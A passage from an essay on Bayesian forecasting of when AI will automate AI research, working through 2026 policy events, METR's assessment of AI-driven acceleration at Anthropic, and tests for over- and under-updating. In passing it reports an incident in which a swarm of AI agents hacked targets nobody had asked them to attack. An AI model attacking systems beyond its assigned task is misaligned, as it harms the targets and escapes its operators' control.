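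Policy events rarely meet this condition. Suppose all five are reactions to one alarm, such as a dangerous incident at an AI company. The alarm has a 60% chance of happening if SAR is close and a 30% chance if it isn't. Five bodies then decide separately whether to act, each with a 65% chance of acting if there has been an alarm and a 15% chance if there hasn't. Any single act has a 45% chance if SAR is close and a 30% chance if it isn't, so its ratio is 1.5, as before. But the chance that all five bodies act is 7.0% if SAR is close and 3.5% if it isn't, so the five acts together have a ratio of 2. That raises the probability that SAR is close from 25% to only 40%.

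Even a hundred such acts could not push the ratio above 2, because they can only show that the alarm happened, and the alarm is twice as likely if SAR is close.

The correct rule for two events is:

P(E1 and E2 | A) = P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A and E1)

The forecaster may therefore always multiply, provided that she judges each new event as someone who already knows about the earlier ones. In the example, the ratios shrink quickly:

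| Act | Ratio on its own | Ratio given the earlier acts | The same in decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| Third | 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| All five | 7.6 (wrong) | 2.0 | 3.01 |

The last column uses log odds, which let the forecaster add the effects of several events instead of multiplying them. She writes her prior odds in decibels, adds a line for each event, and converts the total back to a probability. Even odds are 0 decibels, and a prior of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, is −4.77. Adding 3.01 gives −1.76, which is a probability of 40%. She can see which event changed her forecast most, and if she later finds out that two lines came from the same briefing, she can correct one of them without redoing the rest.

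Dependence can also make a later event more informative. If companies have just promised to police themselves, a government has less reason to pass a strict law. A strict law that follows anyway is more surprising than it would have been without the promise, and the forecaster may learn more from it about how worried officials are.

### From the summer's incidents to the Super Intelligence Force

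Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. He gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he was worried by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

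Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide. He was not asking companies to stop training models. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

The essay came after months of pressure. The newsletter writer Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and other companies had reported incidents of their own, and that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made safety a mainstream concern. The government was already working on a voluntary scheme. The White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, an executive order of 2 June, had called for "coordinated action" across federal agencies on the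 security risks of advanced AI. Three days before the essay, a group of policy advocates urged President Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the voluntary framework that supported this order.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Alberto reports that Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

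On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House. He and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative news site, quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. In a clause that closely matches the summer's incidents, the companies commit to making sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

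*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord creates no new legal duties. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories do concede that it "may make sense" to turn the accord's steps into law as the technology develops.

Hours after the lunch, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that, according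 to media accounts of its charter, the Force will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches.

A small diagram can show which of these events share causes. Each arrow means "made more likely" and reflects a judgement that a critic could dispute.

```
scenario (A, B or C)
      |
      v
AI progress and incidents, summer 2026
      |                |              |
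      v                v              v
Amodei's essay ---> accord -------> Force
                       ^              ^
                       |              |
public opinion, midterm elections, rivalry with China
      |
      v
renaming order
```

The scenario affects the essay, the accord and the Force only through what happened over the summer. They are therefore three pieces of noisy evidence about the same events, mixed with politics that would have been much the same in any scenario. The arrow from the essay to the accord is well supported. Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the accord "advocated similar steps" to the evaluators he had proposed. Two of the six companies had promised outside scrutiny before the lunch.

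### Working the update

A hypothetical forecaster starts on 28 September with priors of 30% for scenario A (SAR by the end of 2028 and a takeoff of under a year), 30% for B (SAR by then but a slower takeoff) and 40% for C (SAR later or never). She has already adjusted these for Amodei's essay, treating it as the opinion of one well-placed company leader, but she hasn't studied the reports on the summer's incidents.

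The renaming order has the most dramatic title of the three, but it is the easiest to judge. Its full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that this means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The order's opening section claims that today's systems far exceed what anyone envisioned when the field got its name, but the definition would also cover a program that recommends films.

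Hindustan Times describes the order's aim as improving public opinion of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter AI guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump also likes renaming things. The headline of *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the order after the renaming of a gulf and a lake. Neither motive depends on how soon SAR arrives, so the forecaster judges the order equally likely under A, B and C.

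She first describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on safety controls, signed by the White House and most of the leading American AI companies by the end of 2026. She puts the chance of this at 50% under A, 45% under B and 35% under C. It was fairly likely even under C, because voters wanted guardrails, an election was five weeks away, and a voluntary agreement might help the companies avoid a law. Under A and B the companies would also have had more alarming results to show officials. Her estimates for A and B differ only slightly because the two scenarios should look nearly the same until SAR arrives.

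She describes the Force as a new federal body, set up by the end of 2026, to coordinate policy on advanced AI. Given the accord, she puts the probability of such a body at 60% under A, 58% under B and 50% under C. The June order had called for coordination between agencies, and after the accord the White House had six companies' promises to follow up. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* relays a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies had been seeking a bigger role in evaluating AI models, which helps explain the choice of Clayton in any scenario.

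| | A | B | C | Log odds of A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 30% | 40% | −1.25 |
| Renaming order | Equal | Equal | Equal | No change |
| Likelihood of the accord | 50% | 45% | 35% | +1.55 |
| Probability after the accord | 35% | 32% | 33% | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of the Force, given the accord | 60% | 58% | 50% | +0.79 |
| Probability after the Force | 38% | 33% | 29% | 1.09 |

Multiplying the priors by the accord's likelihoods gives 0.150, 0.135 and 0.140. These add up to 0.425, so A's posterior probability is 0.150 ÷ 0.425, or about 35%.

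### Judging the Force as if the accord hadn't happened

Someone reading about the Force on 4 October might ask how likely a president was to create such a body, without thinking about the accord. Reasonable answers to that question might be 40% under A, 35% under B and 25% under C. Updating the post-accord probabilities with these figures gives about 42%, 33% and 25%, so A ends up 12 points above its prior instead of 8.

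The Force now adds 2.04 decibels to the log odds of A against C, instead of 0.79. The Force is more likely under A partly because the accord was more likely under A, so the extra 1.25 decibels count the accord a second time.

The two sets of likelihoods are consistent. Under A, for instance, the accord had a 50% chance, and the Force had a 60% chance with the accord and a 40% chance overall. The Force must therefore have had a 20% chance without the accord. The same calculation gives 16% under B and 12% under C. A negative result would have meant that the forecaster had contradicted herself.

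She can also check her work by entering the events in the opposite order. If she enters the Force first, its ratio for A against C is 40% ÷ 25%, or 1.6. The accord's likelihoods given the Force are then 75% under A and 70% under C, a ratio of 1.07. The product is 1.71, the same as the 1.43 × 1.2 she gets by starting with the accord. Whichever event she enters second shifts the odds much less than it would alone.

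The same mistake becomes easier to make as the number of announcements grows. On 5 November the Department of Justice announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the new task force will be the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, among other jobs, and that it takes over the work of an AI task force from January. Once Clayton's Force existed, the department was likely to give this job to the AI task force it already had. The new name isn't evidence either, because Trump had ordered agencies to use it. For someone who knew about the earlier events, a likelihood ratio of 1 is close enough.

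Several news reports of one event also count as only one piece of evidence. The forecaster may read about the Force in a dozen articles, but after the first she learns only details.

### Other priors and other ratios

In the example, A overtakes C as the most likely scenario. This result is easy to quote, but it is also the most sensitive to the choice of priors. A forecaster who had started at 25%, 30% and 45% would have ended with the three scenarios almost level, at 32%, 34% and 34%. The next table applies the same likelihoods to priors further from those in the example.

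| Starting view | Prior for A, B and C | After the accord and the Force | With the Force judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 5%, 10%, 85% | 8%, 14%, 78% | 10%, 16%, 74% |
| Undecided | 30%, 30%, 40% | 38%, 33%, 29% | 42%, 33%, 25% |
| Expects SAR soon | 50%, 25%, 25% | 58%, 25%, 17% | 62%, 24%, 14% |

All three forecasters should now think SAR by the end of 2028 somewhat more likely, but none of them has a reason to change sides. The sceptic goes from 15% to 22%, the undecided forecaster from 60% to 71%, and the one who expects SAR soon from 75% to 83%.

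They have also learned hardly anything about the speed of takeoff. The undecided forecaster initially assigned half of her probability of an early SAR to A, and that share is now 53%. The change is this small because she judged that A and B look alike to officials in Washington, which is hard to dispute while SAR hasn't arrived. Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development bears on takeoff much more directly than anything the White House did.

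The conclusions are more sensitive to the ratios. Suppose someone puts the accord at 50%, 40% and 20% under A, B and C, and the Force, given the accord, at 60%, 55% and 40%. The undecided forecaster would then end at 48%, 35% and 17%. These likelihoods are hard to defend, though, because Scenario C includes worlds where SAR arrives in 2029, and in those worlds officials would have seen almost the same things in September 2026 as under B.

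The direction of the update is also open to dispute. A voluntary accord is a mild response, and a government that believed SAR was two years away might have passed binding rules or worked in secret instead. On that view, the accord might have had a 35% chance under A and 40% under B and C. If the Force had a 50% chance under all three, the undecided forecaster would end at 27% for A, 31% for B and 42% for C. This argument has some merit, but it assumes that alarmed officials would have had the votes and the time for something stronger. The accord probably still favours an early SAR slightly, because the president who signed it had rejected a slowdown about two weeks earlier, and its text allows for future laws.

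### What remains after the summer's incidents

The forecaster in the example hadn't studied the summer's incidents. Suppose a second forecaster read the technical reports as they came out and revised her probabilities at the time. To keep the comparison simple, assume her probabilities on 28 September were also 30%, 30% and 40%.

She already knows most of what the signatories were reacting to, so she learns much less about AI from the accord. It is still some evidence, because officials and companies may have seen test results that she hasn't. She might put the probability of the accord at 50%, 48% and 46%, and that of the Force, given the accord, at 60%, 59% and 58%. Her updated forecast is then 32%, 30% and 38%. A gains 2 points, compared with 8 in the main example. The other 6 came from information that the first forecaster could have got directly, and in more detail, by reading the reports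 herself.

One could also defend a ratio of 1 for every event, including the essay. Amodei had been making similar arguments for some time. In June, he had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move too slowly for AI. He also had commercial reasons to want rivals to slow down. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. The only step Anthropic took alone was to admit evaluators, a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product.

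Neither side gave up much by agreeing to the accord, so their agreement is weak evidence of their intentions. The companies kept control of their own safety work, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised part of it. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) argues that technology companies have repeatedly done what Trump wanted in order to protect their business, so they may have signed only because he asked. Trump got a response to the hacking incidents without having to pass a law.

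The Force looks like ordinary politics too. Trump's announcement tasked it with keeping America in the lead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Presidents had reasons to say such things long before AI could write code. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups among those the Force will consult, which suggests a broad political exercise more than an emergency response. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, questioned whether the Force would do anything beyond public relations.

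Someone who accepts all of this leaves the probabilities at 30%, 30% and 40%. That is nearly right for a forecaster who follows AI closely, and the difference between 30% and 32% is too small to argue about. The reasoning is less convincing for everyone else. AI agents are more likely to hack companies if they are very capable, and the accord did respond to such incidents. A reader who hadn't heard about the summer's incidents should learn something from six competing companies feeling they had to promise that their models wouldn't break into other people's computers.

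### How events reach the forecaster

So far the forecaster has taken the list of events as given. But she heard about the accord and the Force because journalists thought them worth reporting, and months without such news are also evidence.

The Trump administration often announces AI policies. The White House fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists earlier actions from January, July and December 2025 and March 2026. Including the Genesis Mission of November 2025 and the June order itself, at least six of the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026 had a notable action.

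Suppose exactly six of the 18 months had a notable act, and the chance of one in any given month was 40% under A and 30% under C. A month with an act then has a ratio of 40% ÷ 30%, or 1.33, and a quiet month has a ratio of 60% ÷ 70%, or 0.86. If the months are treated as independent, counting only the six eventful ones gives a ratio of 5.6 in favour of A. Including the 12 quiet months multiplies this by 0.16, and the result is 0.88, which slightly favours C because six eventful months in 18 is roughly what one would expect under C.

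Advocates select evidence more deliberately. A writer who believes that SAR is close can cite Amodei's essay, the accord and the Force, while a sceptic covering the same few weeks can cite Trump's refusal to slow down, the accord's lack of legal force and Anthropic's plan to sell shares. Both accounts may be entirely accurate.

When an advocate supplies the evidence, the forecaster should ask how likely the advocate was to find that much. Suppose that 20 policy events could have happened in a year, independently of each other, each with a 45% chance if SAR is close and a 30% chance if it isn't. An advocate cites five that did happen. Multiplying their likelihood ratios of 1.5 gives 7.6, which overstates the evidence because the advocate had 20 events to choose from. The chance that at least five happen is 98% if SAR is close and 76% if it isn't. If the advocate would cite five whenever at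 least five happened, the ratio is only about 1.3. The forecaster can learn more by asking what happened with the other 15.

She can still learn from advocates. They often notice events that others miss, and each event is a fact no matter who points it out. She only has to avoid treating the events they choose as the whole record.

### A fixed list of things to watch

The best protection against selection is to decide in advance what to look at. The forecaster writes down a list of possible events, each with a deadline, and estimates how likely each is under every scenario. When a deadline passes she enters the result, whether or not the event happened. A list made after the Force's announcement might include these rows, shown for A and C only:

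| Event | Chance under A | Chance under C | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committees at all six companies meet by 31 January 2027 | 70% | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| The Force recommends a legal duty to report AI incidents | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Congress approves new money for testing advanced models by mid-2027 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| A leading company stops training its best models for three months or more before mid-2027 | 15% | 6% | 2.5 | 0.90 |

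The companies have already promised to hold the committee meetings. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December, says the companies told the White House that the committees would meet by that date, and that they would set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The meetings will probably make news, but the forecaster can see from the table that she expected them in either scenario. The row is still useful for judging whether companies keep such promises.

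If none of the last three events happens in the first half of 2027, their ratios multiply to about 0.66, assuming the rows are independent. This would reduce the odds of A against C by about a third and cancel most of the increase from the accord and the Force. Without the list, she probably wouldn't have updated on the absence of these events.

The rows aren't independent. If the Force recommends a reporting duty, Congress is more likely to approve money for testing. After entering each result, the forecaster should therefore revise the remaining likelihoods before she learns the next result. She should also ask someone who disagrees with her to add rows, because a list written by one person can be as selective as news coverage.

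A fixed list will miss surprises such as the order to rename artificial intelligence, which nobody would have listed. When something unexpected happens, she can add it, but she should first name other events she would have found equally important and check whether any of them didn't happen. She can also enter it under a broader heading, such as "the White House makes a major announcement on AI this quarter". She can estimate that heading's likelihood from the past, and it applies equally to quarters in which nothing is announced.

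## Checking whether the updates were the right size

A forecaster won't find out for years whether her probabilities for SAR were sensible, and even then she will learn little from a single outcome. In the meantime, she can keep a dated record of her forecasts and check how they change over time for signs that she reacts too much or too little. The probabilities below are illustrative unless they come from a source.

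### Predictable revisions

Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 but expects to say 40% next month, because she thinks a forthcoming government report will be alarming. She already has the information that makes her expect the higher figure, so she should move to 40% now. The probabilities she might hold after the next piece of news, weighted by how likely each one is, must average out to the probability she holds today:

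P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E)

The rule concerns the average, so she can still think that her next revision will probably be downward. For example, she might see a 90% chance of a quiet month, which would lower her forecast to 28%, and a 10% chance of a striking event, which would raise it to 48%. The average is 0.9 × 28% + 0.1 × 48%, or 30%, which is already her forecast, so she has no reason to change it yet.

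She should apply the rule to the probability of SAR by a fixed deadline, not to her median date, because the median can shift later as months pass without SAR, even if she has made no mistake.

### How much movement is too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this rule into a test that works even if nobody knows what the right forecast was. The paper measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability. Uncertainty is therefore largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

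To prove this, let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. The average of q must be p, so the average of (q − p)² equals the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), which simplifies to the same expression.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is also 3/16.

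A forecaster who starts at 30% should therefore expect her squared changes to sum to 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, by the time the question resolves. If she moves up or down by 10 points every week for a year, they sum to 52 × 0.01, or 0.52, about two and a half times as much. Weekly changes of one point would sum to about 0.005.

A total of 0.52 is suspicious but doesn't prove that she made a mistake. Because movement can't be negative and must average 0.21, a perfect Bayesian could reach 0.52 up to 40% of the time (0.21 ÷ 0.52). For us to be 95% sure that she was updating badly, her total on this one question would have to reach 4.2, which would take eight years of weekly 10-point swings. For forecasts that start at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove a tighter cutoff of 2.07 and suspect that the true one is about 1.31.

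Combining many questions is more practical. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before using the standard version of their test. Reaching that total would take about 14 settled questions that started at 30%. If some questions are still open, the forecaster can compare the movement with the fall in uncertainty so far.

They applied the test to a tournament in which more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters moved 20% more than they should have. People who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so a forecaster who finds excess movement in her record on ordinary political questions should suspect it in her AI forecasts too.

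The test works only for probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that no sequence of changes in an expected value, such as an expected date, is suspicious in itself, because how large a change is reasonable depends on the range of possible values. A three-year jump in someone's expected date for SAR might be an overreaction if she had put all her probability within a five-year range, but reasonable if she had spread it over a century.

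### Weak news and strong news

Edwards's experiments with poker chips found that people update too little, which seems to contradict the tournament result. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer an explanation in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. Psychologists had studied strong evidence and generalised from it. None of the 21 earlier papers in a survey they looked at had tested evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1.5.

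Their own experiment used a similar task with 500 people and 16 strengths of evidence. Participants started at 50% and received one signal. When the true likelihood ratio was 2 or more, they updated too little. Between 1.5 and 2 they were roughly right, and below 1.5 they updated too much. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers, in which S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

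perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76

Applying it to ratios of the kind that forecasters give policy events produces these figures:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct move from 50% | Actual move from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | to 51% | to 52% |
| 1.1 | 1.16 | to 52% | to 54% |
| 1.2 | 1.27 | to 55% | to 56% |
| 2 | 1.95 | to 67% | to 66% |
| 10 | 5.3 | to 91% | to 84% |

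The errors at the top of the table are small, but they accumulate. Ten independent events with a true ratio of 1.1 should raise a probability of 25% to 46%. Someone who treats each ratio as 1.16 reaches 59%. In another part of the experiment, people who received several signals at once paid too little attention to how many there were, an error in the opposite direction. That is less likely to offset the overestimate for a reader of policy news, who sees the signals one at a time over many months.

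Poker-chip tasks are artificial and the rewards are small, so Augenblick and colleagues also studied markets. They used over five million bets on more than 20,000 sports events, and over four million daily prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. They couldn't observe how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time left until the outcome as a substitute. Today's news usually reveals little about share prices in three months but a lot about tomorrow's. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. For options, the switch came about two weeks before expiry.

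Forecasters are likely to overreact to policy news about SAR by the end of 2028, because that outcome is distant and most policy events have likelihood ratios below 1.5. They are likely to underreact to decisive evidence, such as outside inspectors confirming that AI is running a company's research. A habit of dismissing announcements may contribute to this.

Research on skilled forecasters also favours small changes. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts, while less accurate ones tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. Much of this evidence is correlational, and people who start with a better forecast have less reason to change it. But the tournament also trained some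 participants, and smaller updates accounted for part of their improvement in accuracy.

Copying only the small steps can backfire. Suppose the evidence justifies a move from 30% to 60%, and a cautious forecaster gets there in ten monthly steps of 3 points. After the first few steps, anyone could predict the next one. Her squared changes sum to only 0.009, compared with 0.09 for a single jump. Small steps are a good sign only when they go in both directions.

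Researchers could run a similar check on forecasting platforms, which keep a dated history of each question. For every announcement on a list chosen in advance, they could record the community's probability the day before, the day after and a month later. The community overreacts to policy news if the first change tends to reverse, and underreacts if it tends to continue.

### METR's report on Anthropic

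The largest recent revision of AI timelines followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for more than 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but did get free use of its models.

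METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team, but not all, agreed with this conclusion.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models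 from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which may exaggerate the speedup.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. People were still doing the research, with AI's help, and METR didn't think AI could yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

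Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said about an older model a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for it to run, and the experiment may turn out to be useless.

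Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public and removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

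For anyone outside Anthropic, then, the report is mostly expert testimony. Readers have to judge it much as they would an official's claim that secret briefings alarmed him, although METR did publish its methods, its doubts and part of its data.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published the forecasts that put SAR in 2027, largely because of METR's report. Lifland's own median had been around 2030.

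They first separated AI's effect from the rest of the acceleration, and estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure. They then compared this estimate with the model behind their August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

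The forecasters then used several methods to estimate a new date for SAR. The simplest, which extended the recent pace of progress in a straight line, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff members' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The forecasters also went back to the August model and kept only the simulations that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because the simulations that met both conditions showed slower growth.

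Filtering the simulations treats 1.7 as if METR had observed it exactly. METR's range for total acceleration is 1.3 to 3, and with a total of 1.3, AI's share would be a speed-up of only about 1.24. A forecaster who fully trusted the August model should also have doubted METR's finding. Suppose she gave a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance, and thought METR's finding was six times as likely if the speed-up was that large. Her probability would then rise to only 20%.

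So anyone who came to believe in a speed-up of 1.7 must have trusted the model less than a 4% forecast implies, or had other evidence for the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues had both. They set out possible reasons why the model had been wrong, though they reached no firm conclusion, and they said many other factors had influenced them. Their August forecast was nearly three months old, so they might not still have said 4% on 4 November.

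### Was the finding predictable?

Zvi Mowshowitz thought most of this revision came too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and he asked what people had expected METR to find when it looked inside. He made only minor changes to his own forecasts, because he had already made the major ones. In his later post on the new timelines, he agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

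His complaint applies the rule about predictable revisions. Suppose that in October a forecaster gave an early SAR a 50% chance, thought an outside evaluator was 70% likely to confirm the companies' claims, and would have raised her forecast to 65% if it did. Her forecast would have had to fall to 15% if it didn't, since 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 15% is 50%. If she wouldn't have dropped that far, she should already have been above 50%.

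The public record before November supports him in part:

- In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day as before, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.
- In July, METR's Thomas Kwa argued from the code figures that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa (2026) gave this as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.
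- In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga (2026) reported at the time.
- In late September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

He also points out that Anthropic had already estimated, in its documentation for a Haiku model, that its index was rising about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR raised the estimate to 1.9 by including newer internal models. The increase is well within METR's margin of error, so the benchmark figure alone can't justify a large revision.

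There were also good reasons to discount the companies' claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it too early to tell. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. Anthropic's planned share sale also gave it a reason to advertise rapid progress.

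The disagreement comes down to how likely the companies were to make such statements if there had been no large speed-up. Here are two readers who both start with a 40% chance that the speed-up is large:

| | Reader who doubts company claims | Reader who trusts them |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for the company statements | 1.5 | 6 |
| Probability after the statements | 50% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio for METR's finding, given the statements | 4 | 4 |
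| Probability after METR's report | 80% | 94% |

The doubter moves 30 points in November and the truster 14, although they agree completely about METR. So a large revision in November doesn't show that a forecaster overreacted to the report. She may have been too sceptical beforehand, or reasonably sceptical and then reassured.

Mowshowitz seems right that the AI Futures Project could have made part of its revision in September, when the 1.5 figure came out. He is less convincing when he treats METR's finding as something everyone should have assumed. Anthropic's August statement gave outsiders too low a figure, if anything. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put the speed-up just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. A reader who had believed the public version would therefore still have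 learned something from METR's finding. METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

METR's confirmation deserved real weight, because METR had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate and hadn't expected to find so much acceleration. METR also ruled out computing power as the cause, which outsiders couldn't have done. But the confirmation was only partly independent, because METR relied on Anthropic's records, staff and index, and never tested the unreleased models itself. Any flaw in the index would mislead both METR and Anthropic. The finding also covers only one company and easy-to-grade tasks. This evidence justifies moving a forecast substantially towards an early SAR, but not being confident that the speed-up is close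 to 1.7. Mowshowitz's probability of somewhat under 50% for SAR in 2027 reflects that uncertainty better than a forecast made as if 1.7 were certain.

### What the track records show

A forecaster can also learn how far to trust other people's forecasts, and her own habits, by looking at how earlier ones turned out. Todd did this in October 2026 for the previous 18 months, including his own forecasts. These are some of the results he lists:

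| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
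| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Median AI researcher in December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in maths | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof |

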